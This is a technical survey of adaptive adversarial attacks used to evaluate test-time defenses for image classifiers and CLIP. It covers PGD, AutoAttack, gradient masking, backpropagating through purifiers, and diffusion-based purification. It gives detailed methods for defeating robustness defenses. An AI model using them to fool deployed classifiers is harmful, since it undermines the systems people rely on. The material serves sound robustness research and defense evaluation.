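# Adaptive attacks for evaluating test-time adversarial defenses

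## Test-time defenses, their attackers and how robustness is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually an image, chosen to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. Even when the change is too faint for a person to notice, undefended neural networks fail against it almost completely. Most lasting protection has come from changing how a network is trained. A test-time defense instead does extra work on each image the model receives, such as cleaning up the image, adjusting the model to it, or correcting the model's internal representation of it. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defense and targets the whole defended system. Published robustness figures for test-time defenses depend heavily on whether anyone ran such an attack.

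### The worst case and its measurement

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ its correct label, and $L$ a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y), \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ determines how that size is measured. With $p=\infty$, the usual choice for images, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Image files store 256 levels per colour channel, so budgets are written as fractions of 255, and 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels. With $p=2$, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks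 to minimize the maximum loss within the budget, averaged over the data. This method, called adversarial training, is the defense that has held up best.

Nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly for a large network. An attack searches for the worst perturbation, and the one it finds has at most the loss of the true worst one. Measured robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that held-out data, by contrast, give an unbiased estimate of ordinary risk. More test images do not remove the error in robust accuracy, because it comes from the search.

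A defense's measured accuracy can fall sharply under a stronger attack. PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) at a budget of 8/255 under the kind of attack its inventors had used. Uesato and colleagues pushed it below 10% with a stronger one. Their bound for an adversarially trained network stayed at about 47%, its original figure. The original figures had therefore ranked the two defenses in the wrong order.

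### PGD and its successors

The simplest gradient attack computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^{t}), y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ clips the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) uses a typical setting, with a budget of 4/255 and ten steps of 1/255 from a random starting point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their networks were static models with fixed parameters, no test-time defense and informative gradients.

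PGD can fail even on static models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to the fixed step size and the usual loss. Its variant, APGD, starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

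The loss matters more than one might expect. Write $z_i$ for the logits, the raw class scores, and $p_i$ for the probabilities that the softmax function makes of them. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is

$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i .$$

When the model gives the right class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every term in the gradient shrinks, and rounding can turn the gradient into exact zeros. Multiplying all logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any prediction, so a model can look robust just because its logits are large.

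The margin loss, $\max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y$, avoids the softmax and is positive exactly when the model errs, though its size still depends on the scale of the logits. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides that scale out:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. On one CIFAR-10 model Croce and Hein measured 89.48% robust accuracy using APGD with cross-entropy. A version of APGD that used DLR to steer images towards chosen wrong classes brought the same model, at the same budget, to 0.00%.

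AutoAttack is the standard attack suite. It runs APGD twice, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the difference of logits ratio loss. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the label, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. For 48 of 49 static models, the suite found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defenses.

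### CLIP as a classifier

Many test-time defenses from 2025 and 2026 protect one particular static model, CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs, so that an image and its matching text end up close together in a shared space. To classify, the user writes one description per class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP picks the description most similar to the image. This is zero-shot classification: it needs no labelled examples from the new task. With $v(x)$ for the image's embedding and $t_i$ for that of the $i$-th description, the probability of class $i$ is

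$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v(x), t_i)/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(v(x), t_j)/T)} .$$

The temperature $T$ sets how sharply CLIP separates the classes. Radford and colleagues learned it during training, starting from 0.07, and capped the scaling of the logits at a factor of 100, which corresponds to the usual value of 0.01. At that temperature, a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity over a rival class becomes a lead of 10 in the logits, or odds of about 22,000 to one. The temperature doesn't change which class wins, but scaling the logits this much can make the cross-entropy gradient too small to be useful, so an attacker on CLIP has a reason to try the other losses too.

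Plain PGD is enough to defeat undefended CLIP. The descriptions stay fixed for a given task, so CLIP is effectively an image encoder with a linear classifier on top, and PGD applies without changes. Su and Balogh report an average accuracy over 13 datasets of 62.57% on clean images and 0.11% under the PGD attack described above. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports a drop from 63.9% to 0.0% at the same budget.

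Defenses that leave the trained weights unchanged are attractive because adversarial training takes a lot of compute and helps models like CLIP less than it helps small networks. TeCoA, the first method to fine-tune CLIP on adversarial images, reaches only 8.54% robust accuracy in Su and Balogh's comparison, and its clean accuracy drops to 35.63%.

### What a test-time defense adds

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) sorts these defenses by what they alter. Input purification changes the image before the classifier processes it, for instance by taking a few gradient steps on an auxiliary objective or by denoising the image with a generative model. Model adaptation instead changes the classifier's parameters, internal statistics or activations, and a defense may combine both approaches.

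Under either heading the same components recur, and Croce and colleagues counted them in the nine defenses they studied:

- **Iterative algorithms**, in all nine. Five use gradient descent, with anything from a single step to 40.
- **Auxiliary networks**, in seven. These compute the goal of the optimisation or edit the image directly.
- **Randomness**, in three, either as noise added to the input or through random choices such as which image transformations to apply.
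- **External data**, in one. That defense compares the input with a collection of other images, so its answer depends on more than the image in question.

CLIP defenses fit the same scheme. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) proposes a test-time counterattack, which counts as purification because it perturbs the incoming image to push its embedding away from its original position. Su and Balogh correct the embedding itself, which counts as model adaptation.

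AutoAttack was built for static models, and RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, excludes models that are randomised or that optimise during inference. Published robustness figures for test-time defenses therefore come mostly from evaluations that their inventors designed.

### The defended system and its attacker

Write $D$ for the defense and $r$ for its random draws. $D$ takes an image and returns whatever the classifier then works with: a purified image, or the image together with adjusted parameters or activations. The defended system predicts with $f(D(x; r))$, and the adaptive attacker solves

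$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{r}\, L\big(f(D(x+\delta;\, r)),\, y\big).$$

A defense-unaware attack leaves $D$ out of the search. It computes

$$\delta_0 = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

on the static model, and only afterwards does the evaluator feed $x+\delta_0$ to the defended one. Since $\delta_0$ is among the perturbations open to the adaptive attacker, an ideal adaptive attack can never do worse. It may do far better. Uesato and colleagues singled out this transfer from a model to its defended version as a faulty test, because the defended version may have weak points of its own, in places where the original has none.

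*FPT-Noise* (2025), a CLIP defense, still assumes attackers who have full access to the model's weights and gradients but are "unaware of any Test-Time defense operations". Such attackers may well exist, but a robustness figure measured against them holds only until they learn of the defense. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) see "no justification" for studying such attackers and consider surviving them a bare minimum.

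They recommend the white-box threat model as the standard. The attacker knows the architecture, the weights, any auxiliary networks, the defense's algorithm and settings, and the correct label of the image. For CLIP, the attacker also knows the class descriptions. Only the values of the random draws $r$ are hidden, and the attacker still knows their distribution. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a small key is public.

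Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace such a key and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. New random noise for each image meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the expected output with the observed one.

When a defense uses external data, Croce and colleagues let the attacker use the same images if they are hard-coded into the defense, and otherwise let the attacker guess at their distribution. The attacker must stay within the norm and budget specified in the defense's robustness claim. An attack that exceeds the budget reveals something about the model but does not refute that claim.

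### Gradient masking and the turn to adaptive attacks

Even with full knowledge of a defended model, an attacker gains little from a gradient attack if the gradients are uninformative. A model exhibits gradient masking when adversarial inputs still exist but its gradients do not help an attacker find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use "obfuscated gradients" only for cases where the defense's design makes masking inevitable, and they distinguish three forms.

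Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomised defenses, where each gradient reflects a single draw of $r$ and the defense makes a new draw for the next image. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network in a loop. For example, forty rounds of purification, when unrolled, behave like an extremely deep network, and the product of derivatives along it can become extremely small or large. Common components of test-time defenses, especially iteration and randomness, can easily cause all three problems.

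Athalye and colleagues proposed a remedy for each. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces the troublesome step with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient, and expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over random draws. A change of variable handles loops. The attacker writes $x = h(z)$, with a differentiable $h$ whose outputs the defense leaves unchanged, and searches over $z$, which removes the loop from the gradient.

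They then tested nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, all claiming white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, reducing four of the seven to 0% accuracy. The two defenses without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training.

After that, adaptive evaluation became normal. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, put the share of defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They took thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, almost all published with an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one using existing techniques. Defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own, and the attacks that worked were consistently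 simpler than those in the original papers.

No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), agents using 2025 language models broke 87% of a set of homework-style defenses and 37% of real ones without human help. The 2020 paper's advice has held up better, including its first recommendation, which is to attack the whole defense if gradients can pass through it from end to end.

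## Taking gradients through the whole defense

Many test-time defenses are differentiable from end to end, even when they run their own optimisation on every image. An attacker can then treat the defense and the classifier as one long network and run PGD or APGD on it. The ordinary chain rule gives the gradient. Most of the difficulty comes from memory use, gradients that shrink or grow during backpropagation, and code that blocks gradients without warning.

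### Unrolling the inner optimisation

Take a purifier that starts from the incoming image, $z_0 = x+\delta$, and takes $N$ gradient steps to lower an objective $G$, for instance a generative model's measure of how unnatural the image looks:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \nabla G(z_t), \qquad t = 0, \dots, N-1 .$$

The classifier receives $z_N$. Unrolling means treating the $N$ steps as $N$ layers of a network. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, spell out the gradient that a white-box attacker needs:

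$$\nabla_\delta L(f(z_N), y) = J_0^\top J_1^\top \cdots J_{N-1}^\top \, \nabla_{z_N} L(f(z_N), y), \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t} = I - \eta H_t .$$

$H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $G$ at $z_t$. Second derivatives appear because each purification step contains a first derivative of $G$, and the attacker differentiates that step.

For a 32×32 colour image the Hessian has more than nine million entries, but nobody has to build it. Backpropagation carries a single vector from the last step to the first, starting with $v_N = \nabla_{z_N} L(f(z_N), y)$ and applying

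$$v_t = v_{t+1} - \eta H_t v_{t+1} .$$

Automatic differentiation computes the product $H_t v_{t+1}$ directly, using a small multiple of the compute needed for one gradient of $G$. The final vector $v_0$ is the attack gradient.

Attacking some purifiers requires no second derivatives. If a trained network $s$ outputs the update, as in $z_{t+1} = z_t + \alpha s(z_t)$, each step's Jacobian is $I + \alpha\, \partial s/\partial z$, so the attacker needs only first derivatives of $s$.

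Defenses that adapt the model depend on second derivatives even more heavily. Suppose the defense adjusts parameters $u$ by gradient steps on $G(u, x)$, always starting from the same $u_0$. Then

$$\frac{\partial u_{t+1}}{\partial x} = (I - \eta \nabla^2_{uu} G)\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial x} - \eta \nabla^2_{ux} G .$$

Since $u_0$ does not depend on the image, the image influences the parameters only through the mixed second derivative in the last term. An attack that drops this derivative treats the adapted parameters as constants.

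### A purifier for a single number

Let the image be one number and let $G(z) = \tfrac{a}{2}(z-c)^2$, a bowl with curvature $a$ and its lowest point at $c$. Every step multiplies the distance to $c$ by the same factor, so

$$z_N - c = (1-\eta a)^N (z_0 - c), \qquad \frac{dz_N}{dz_0} = (1-\eta a)^N .$$

| $\eta a$ | Derivative after 5 steps | Derivative after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.015 |
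| 1.5 | −0.031 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 2.2 | −2.49 | about 1,470 |

When $\eta a$ is between 0 and 2, the steps converge on $c$ and the derivative vanishes as $N$ grows. When $\eta a$ is above 1, each step overshoots the lowest point and the derivative changes sign with each step. When it is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last and the derivative explodes. For an image, the curvature differs between directions, so a single step size can contract some directions while overshooting in others.

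A derivative of 1,470 is about as useless to an attacker as one of zero. It implies that changing the input by one pixel level, 1/255, shifts the output by 5.8, nearly six times the whole pixel range. The pure quadratic does behave like that, but a real defense clips its images to the valid range, so this linear estimate must fail long before the attacker has taken a full step.

### When a tiny gradient means robustness

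With $\eta a = 0.1$ and 40 steps, the single bowl does remove perturbations. A perturbation of the full 8/255 budget moves the purified value by about an eighth of a pixel level, and this holds for every input because the derivative is the same everywhere. But this purifier maps all images to $c$, so the classifier can't tell them apart. A useful purifier needs many low points, at least one per class.

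If $G$ instead has two bowls, with low points at −1 and +1, each input moves towards the nearer low point. The derivative is still 0.015 everywhere except at 0, where the bowls meet. An input of 0.02 ends up at 0.986 after 40 steps. Lowering that input by 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, gives −0.01, which ends up at −0.985. The output changes by almost 2, although the derivative predicts a change of 0.0004.

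PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defense from the previous section, seems to have been an example of this. Its inventors considered an end-to-end gradient attack impractical because the gradients vanished in the unrolled optimisation. Uesato and colleagues concluded that the long optimisation only hid the model from gradient-based attackers. Their stronger attack did not use backpropagated gradients.

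A derivative at one point cannot distinguish the two situations. It helps to push the input by the full budget in many directions, including some taken from attacks on other models, and compare how far the purified image moves with the distance predicted from the derivative. One large mismatch disproves uniform contraction, but agreement in every direction tried is weaker evidence because the trials may all have missed the border between two bowls.

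PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget uses only the sign of each gradient component, so multiplying the whole gradient by 0.015, or even by $10^{-12}$, doesn't change the attack. In the two-bowl example the sign also points the right way, and a single full-budget step crosses the border. For an $\ell_2$ budget, dividing the gradient by its length also cancels the shrinkage. Neither method can recover a gradient that has rounded to exactly zero. The smallest positive number in half precision is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, and $0.9^N$ drops below it at 158 steps. Using higher precision, or multiplying the loss by a large constant before backpropagation, prevents this.

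On static models with informative gradients, correcting rounding errors in the gradient strengthens an attack only slightly. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes a loss that minimises floating-point error in the gradient. Across five adversarially trained networks for handwritten digits, the largest reduction in robust accuracy relative to cross-entropy was 0.29 percentage points, from 95.09% to 94.80%. AutoAttack, with far more iterations, lowered the same network's robust accuracy to 91.40%.

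Normalising the gradient also leaves its direction unchanged, and sign steps only distort it. With real images, the two bowls become many basins in thousands of dimensions. The gradient then describes how the classifier's loss rises near the bottom of the current basin, but the closest border may lie in a quite different direction. Attackers then turn to approximate backward passes, transferred perturbations or gradient-free search.

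### Fitting the unrolled defense into memory

Backpropagation needs the intermediate activations of every layer, so plain unrolling stores them for all $N$ steps. *LoRID* (2024), which proposes a diffusion-based purifier, states that the memory required is proportional to the product of the batch size, the number of steps and the size of the denoising network. If each step contains a gradient of $G$, the intermediate values from the backward pass that computed it must also be stored.

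Gradient checkpointing trades time for memory. The attacker runs the purifier forward and saves only the iterates $z_t$, discarding all activations. During the backward pass, the attacker recomputes one step at a time from its saved $z_t$, updates the vector $v_t$, and discards the activations again. The iterates are images, and forty of them at CIFAR-10 size take up half a megabyte. Beyond that, the attack needs only enough memory for a single step. Recomputing the steps adds roughly one extra run of the purifier. The gradient stays exact up to rounding as long as the recomputation repeats the same random draws, so the attacker also has to save the random seeds. *DiffAttack* (2023) applies a segment-by-segment version of this method to diffusion purifiers.

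Checkpointing does not reduce the running time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack through a complete diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 GPUs, starting from only 64 correctly classified images. An earlier attempt that needed less compute replaced the backward pass with a learned network. It left accuracy at 69% with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and even at 64/255 it did no better than random noise.

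Implicit differentiation ignores the path and looks only at its end point. Write $x' = x + \delta$ for the incoming image, and suppose the purifier converges to the $z^*$ that minimises $G(z) + \tfrac{b}{2}\|z - x'\|^2$, where the second term keeps the purified image close to the incoming one. At the minimum, $\nabla G(z^*) + b(z^* - x') = 0$. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x'} = b\,(H + bI)^{-1},$$

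with $H$ the Hessian of $G$ at $z^*$. The attacker solves one linear system, using only Hessian–vector products, and memory no longer grows with $N$.

But the formula assumes convergence, and most defenses stop well before that. In the single-bowl example with $b = a$ and $\eta a = 0.1$, implicit differentiation gives 0.5, which is accurate after 40 steps, but the true derivative after five steps is 0.66. The problem is worse for a purifier without the second term. Its output depends on the incoming image only through the starting point, so $b = 0$, the formula returns zero, and the attacker gets no useful gradient.

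Another way to save compute is to compute the perturbation on a copy of the defense with fewer inner steps, then test it on the full version. Croce and colleagues did this with a purifier by Wu and colleagues that takes 20 steps per image. Perturbations computed on a five-step copy, with an approximate backward pass, left the full defense at 61.1% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for perturbations computed on the static model. The scalar example shows how this approach can work or fail. With $\eta a = 0.1$, the five-step copy has a derivative of 0.59 and the 40-step defense has 0.015, so the sign is the same. With $\eta a = 2.2$, the derivatives are −2.49 and +1,470, so every attack step moves in the wrong direction.

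The extreme version keeps only one inner step. Xing and colleagues sketch this attack on their own CLIP defense but report no results. A later section covers attacks on that defense.

Wesego and Rooshenas also use a one-step approximation of the gradient for their main results, and their figures suggest that this choice can change the measured robustness substantially. Their purifier TARO-2 kept 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with the approximation, but 71.09% under AutoAttack with gradients through the complete trajectory. An older purifier, Score-Opt-O, had lower accuracy with the approximation (64.96%) than with the full gradient (74.22%). The full-gradient runs used only 128 images, so their standard error is about four points, and the two attacks differ in more than their gradients. Still, the full gradient can't be assumed to give the stronger attack, so it is sensible to run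 both and rely on the lower accuracy.

### Code that cuts the gradient

Researchers write most of these defenses in PyTorch, where the function that computes the inner gradient has an option called `create_graph`. It is off by default, so the function returns the gradient's value without recording how that value depends on $z_t$. The defense still gives the same output and the attack runs without an error, but every factor $I - \eta H_t$ in the chain rule becomes $I$. Another option, `retain_graph`, does not help because it only keeps an existing record for reuse. Averaging over random draws does not help either, as Wesego and Rooshenas point out, because the same part of the gradient is missing from every sample.

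In the scalar example, this fault gives a derivative of 1 regardless of the step size and the number of steps. That derivative has the wrong magnitude at $\eta a = 0.1$, and it also has the wrong sign at $\eta a = 2.2$ when the number of steps is odd.

*CLIPure* (2025) is the clearest real case. The defense takes ten gradient steps on CLIP's image embedding before classification. The CLIPure-Cos variant moves the embedding towards the embedding of a blank description, "a photo of a .", and the CLIPure-Diff variant uses a diffusion model of embeddings. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the reported robust accuracy was 91.1% for CLIPure-Cos and 88.0% for CLIPure-Diff. When Wesego and Rooshenas kept the second-order terms in the attack's gradient, robust accuracy fell to 0.0% for both variants.

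An appendix to *CLIPure* now confirms that the original evaluation was faulty because it enabled `retain_graph` but not `create_graph`. It also describes how CLIPure-Cos behaves. The gradient of the cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the embedding, and the step size is 30, so the gradient term dominates the updated vector. Detaching that term discards most of what the attacker needs. The steps also overshoot, much like the scalar purifier with $\eta a$ above 1. The embedding swings back and forth, returning close to its original direction after an even number of steps. This explains the excellent clean accuracy and suggests that the purifier did very little purifying.

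The appendix is less convincing about CLIPure-Diff. It reports an average of 59.89% over 13 datasets under the gradient-free Square Attack, but 0.1% under BPDA. The BPDA result is the one that matters against an attacker with full knowledge, yet the appendix's closing summary calls this variant "exceedingly robust", and the paper's abstract gives 91.1%.

Defense code often cuts gradients in plainer ways, by detaching the image from the record between steps or by running the whole loop in a block that disables gradient tracking. Both save memory in normal use, and the attacker simply removes them from the copy under attack. It takes more care when the cut belongs to the design. TARO uses a denoiser to compute a target image $T(z)$, treats that target as fixed, and moves the current image towards it. With plain gradient steps the update is

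$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \beta\,(T(z_t) - z_t) .$$

Attack code that keeps the defense's fixed target computes the Jacobian $(1-\beta)I$, which has no term for the denoiser. The correct Jacobian is $(1-\beta)I + \beta\, \partial T/\partial z$, so an attacker should write the update as the explicit formula above and differentiate through $T$.

Wesego and Rooshenas test whether the fixed target hides anything by removing it, and the robust accuracy of the TARO-3 variant drops only from 88.57% to 87.13%. But removing it also changes the purifier's own update, because the inner gradient then contains $\partial T/\partial z$. The test therefore compares two somewhat different defenses and doesn't fully answer the question.

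Sign operations cause a different problem. Many defenses use PGD for their inner loop and step along $\mathrm{sign}(\nabla G)$. The software differentiates the sign function correctly, but the function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its derivative carries no information about how the input affects the inner loop. Setting `create_graph` doesn't change this. In the copy of the defense used for differentiation, an attacker can replace the sign with a steep smooth function or with the gradient divided by its length.

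A projection that clips each pixel to a fixed range lets the gradient through while the pixel is inside the range and blocks it at the limit. If the range is centred on the incoming image, the limit moves with that image, so part of the gradient should flow through the limit. Code that stores the centre as a constant loses that part of the gradient.

One cheap check catches most of these faults. Pick a random direction $u$ and a small $h$, fix the random seed, and compare $\nabla L \cdot u$ with

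$$\frac{L(x + hu) - L(x - hu)}{2h},$$

where $L$ stands for the loss of the whole defended system. In the scalar example with five steps and $\eta a = 0.1$, the comparison gives 0.59 against a detached gradient's 1. Sign steps can pass the test at small $h$, since their derivative really is uninformative there, so it is worth repeating with an $h$ near the attack's own step size.

### Two defenses that fell to direct gradients

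Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, add Gaussian noise to the image and then take up to ten steps of the form $z_{t+1} = z_t + \alpha_t s(z_t)$, where the output of the score network $s$ points from a noisy image towards a cleaner one. The defense averages the classifier's probabilities over ten such runs, each with fresh noise. They attacked it with BPDA, replacing the whole purification with the identity in the backward pass, and averaged over 15 noise samples at each step. After 100 attack steps, the defense still had 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

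The approximation was unnecessary because the purifier consists of forward passes through a differentiable network, and ten passes are too few to make the gradient vanish. The step size is set to shrink the score by a factor of 0.95 per step, as in a bowl with $\eta a = 0.05$, which leaves a factor of 0.60 after ten steps. Croce and colleagues backpropagated through the purifier and ran only 10 steps of APGD, averaging over 200 noise samples at each step. Robust accuracy fell to 33.7% on 1,000 images. They left the step-size calculation out of the gradient, and including it did not help.

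Greater effort explains little of the difference, because 10 steps of 200 samples make 2,000 noisy gradients per image and the original attack already used 1,500. Croce and colleagues don't separate the effects of the exact gradient, APGD, and averaging more samples per step. If the purifier shrank every direction by the same 0.60, the identity would have given the right gradient signs and exact differentiation would have added little.

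The original results already suggested that the identity was a poor substitute. Without the initial noise, the purifier kept 76.87% accuracy under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, which estimates the gradient of the whole defense from its outputs. Random noise cannot account for that gap. Yoon and colleagues list the full gradient among their attacks, but their main table of adaptive results has no entry for it.

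The second defense, from *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), trains a classifier together with a discriminator, a network that distinguishes clean images from perturbed ones. At inference, the defense purifies the image with only one gradient step towards what the discriminator classifies as clean, within a budget twice the attacker's. Qian and colleagues evaluated it with perturbations transferred from several static models and reported 65.07% on CIFAR-10.

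Croce and colleagues noticed that, in that evaluation, perturbations computed on the defense's own static model did less damage than those computed on a different, adversarially trained network, which suggested that the static model was masking its gradients. The static model had scored 65.40% against a 100-step attack with a margin loss, but APGD with cross-entropy and targeted DLR losses cut that to 7.7%.

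For the full defense, they raised the number of random restarts to 100 and changed the published code only to let gradients flow through the purification step. Robust accuracy fell from 65.07% to 12.6%, about five points above the static model's. They do not report how much of the drop came from the added restarts and how much from the gradient change.

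## Attacks on diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used such a model as a purifier, called DiffPure. It reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, five points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in its comparison. Later attacks reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to below 50%, and to below 20% under stricter scoring.

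### How DiffPure works

DiffPure first mixes the incoming image $x'$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\, \varepsilon .$$

The chosen time $t^*$ lies between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise), and it determines $\alpha$. DiffPure then runs the diffusion model's denoising process from $t^*$ back to 0 in steps of length $h$,

$$z_{t-h} = z_t + \tfrac{\beta_t h}{2}\big(z_t + 2 s(z_t, t)\big) + \sqrt{\beta_t h}\; \xi_t ,$$

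and passes $z_0$ to an ordinary classifier. The network $s$ points towards more probable images, $\beta_t$ is a fixed noise schedule, and $\xi_t$ is fresh noise at every step. On CIFAR-10, $t^* = 0.1$ and $h = 0.001$, which makes 100 steps.

Nie and colleagues prove that added noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but they don't establish how close the two are at $t^* = 0.1$. With the usual schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.90 there. On the model's pixel scale from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while an 8/255 perturbation changes each value by at most 0.063. The noise is larger on each value, but the attacker coordinates the perturbation across all 3,072 values. A full-budget perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 3.3 after scaling, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The protection therefore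 depends on how the denoiser treats what is left of the perturbation. A larger $t^*$ hides more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the image, which lowers clean accuracy.

To compute each gradient, an attacker has to backpropagate through 100 calls of a large network, and the noise differs on every run. Unrolling the process takes too much memory. Purification is also slow. With it, classifying one image took 10.56 seconds on a V100 GPU, compared with 0.055 seconds without it.

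### Gradients from the adjoint method

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second differential equation from the purified image back to $t^*$. Solving this equation computes the gradient and reconstructs $z_t$ along the way, so memory use stays constant. Checkpointing instead computes the gradient using the saved $z_t$.

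The reconstructed points can drift away from the ones the defense actually visited. In the single-bowl purifier of the previous section, with $\eta a = 0.1$, each step multiplies the distance to the low point by 0.9. Running the same rule in reverse multiplies it by 1.1, slightly less than the correct 1.11. After 40 steps forward and 40 back, the reconstructed starting point is only 67% as far from the low point as the original. This is harmless in a single bowl, where the derivative is the same everywhere, but a neural network's derivative changes from point to point, so differentiating at points the defense never visited may give the attacker the wrong gradient.

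Nie and colleagues checked for numerical error. In a one-dimensional example with a known gradient, the error shrank steadily with the step size. Reducing the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 also barely changed DiffPure's measured accuracy. They found that averaging over more than five noise samples did not strengthen the $\ell_\infty$ attack, and they used 20 to be safe. However, averaging cannot remove a systematic error.

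DiffPure was considered free of gradient masking because its accuracy was 85.42% under Square Attack and 89.58% against perturbations transferred from the static model, both above the 70.64% under AutoAttack. Those comparisons show that attacks using the adjoint gradient were stronger than attacks using no gradient through the defense, which is weak evidence against gradient masking.

### The surrogate process

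Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that, like the five-step copy in the previous section, has fewer inner steps than the real defense. The surrogate removes the same total amount of noise in, for example, 10 large steps instead of 100, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. This gives the correct gradient for the surrogate, which differs slightly from the real defense, whereas the adjoint method approximates the real defense's gradient.

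Gradients from the surrogate, a slightly different defense, produced a stronger attack on DiffPure than gradients from the adjoint method. Under PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84% with the surrogate and 74.38% with the adjoint method. For the main experiments later in the paper, Lee and Kim describe a setup of 200 PGD steps, 20 noise samples per gradient and 512 images.

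The choice of attack mattered almost as much, since DiffPure kept 63.60% robust accuracy against AutoAttack with surrogate gradients. AutoAttack was probably weaker because its APGD component relies on comparing losses, and when the noise changes on every run, chance decides some of those comparisons. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the gap between the two attacks was only about two points.

Lee and Kim found similar problems in the evaluations of two other defenses. GDMP, a relative of DiffPure, guides each denoising step towards the input image. Its robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with surrogate gradients. SODEF is not a diffusion defense, but its original evaluation also used the adjoint method. Direct backpropagation lowered its robust accuracy from 57.76% to 49.28%, below the 53.69% of the same classifier with no defense.

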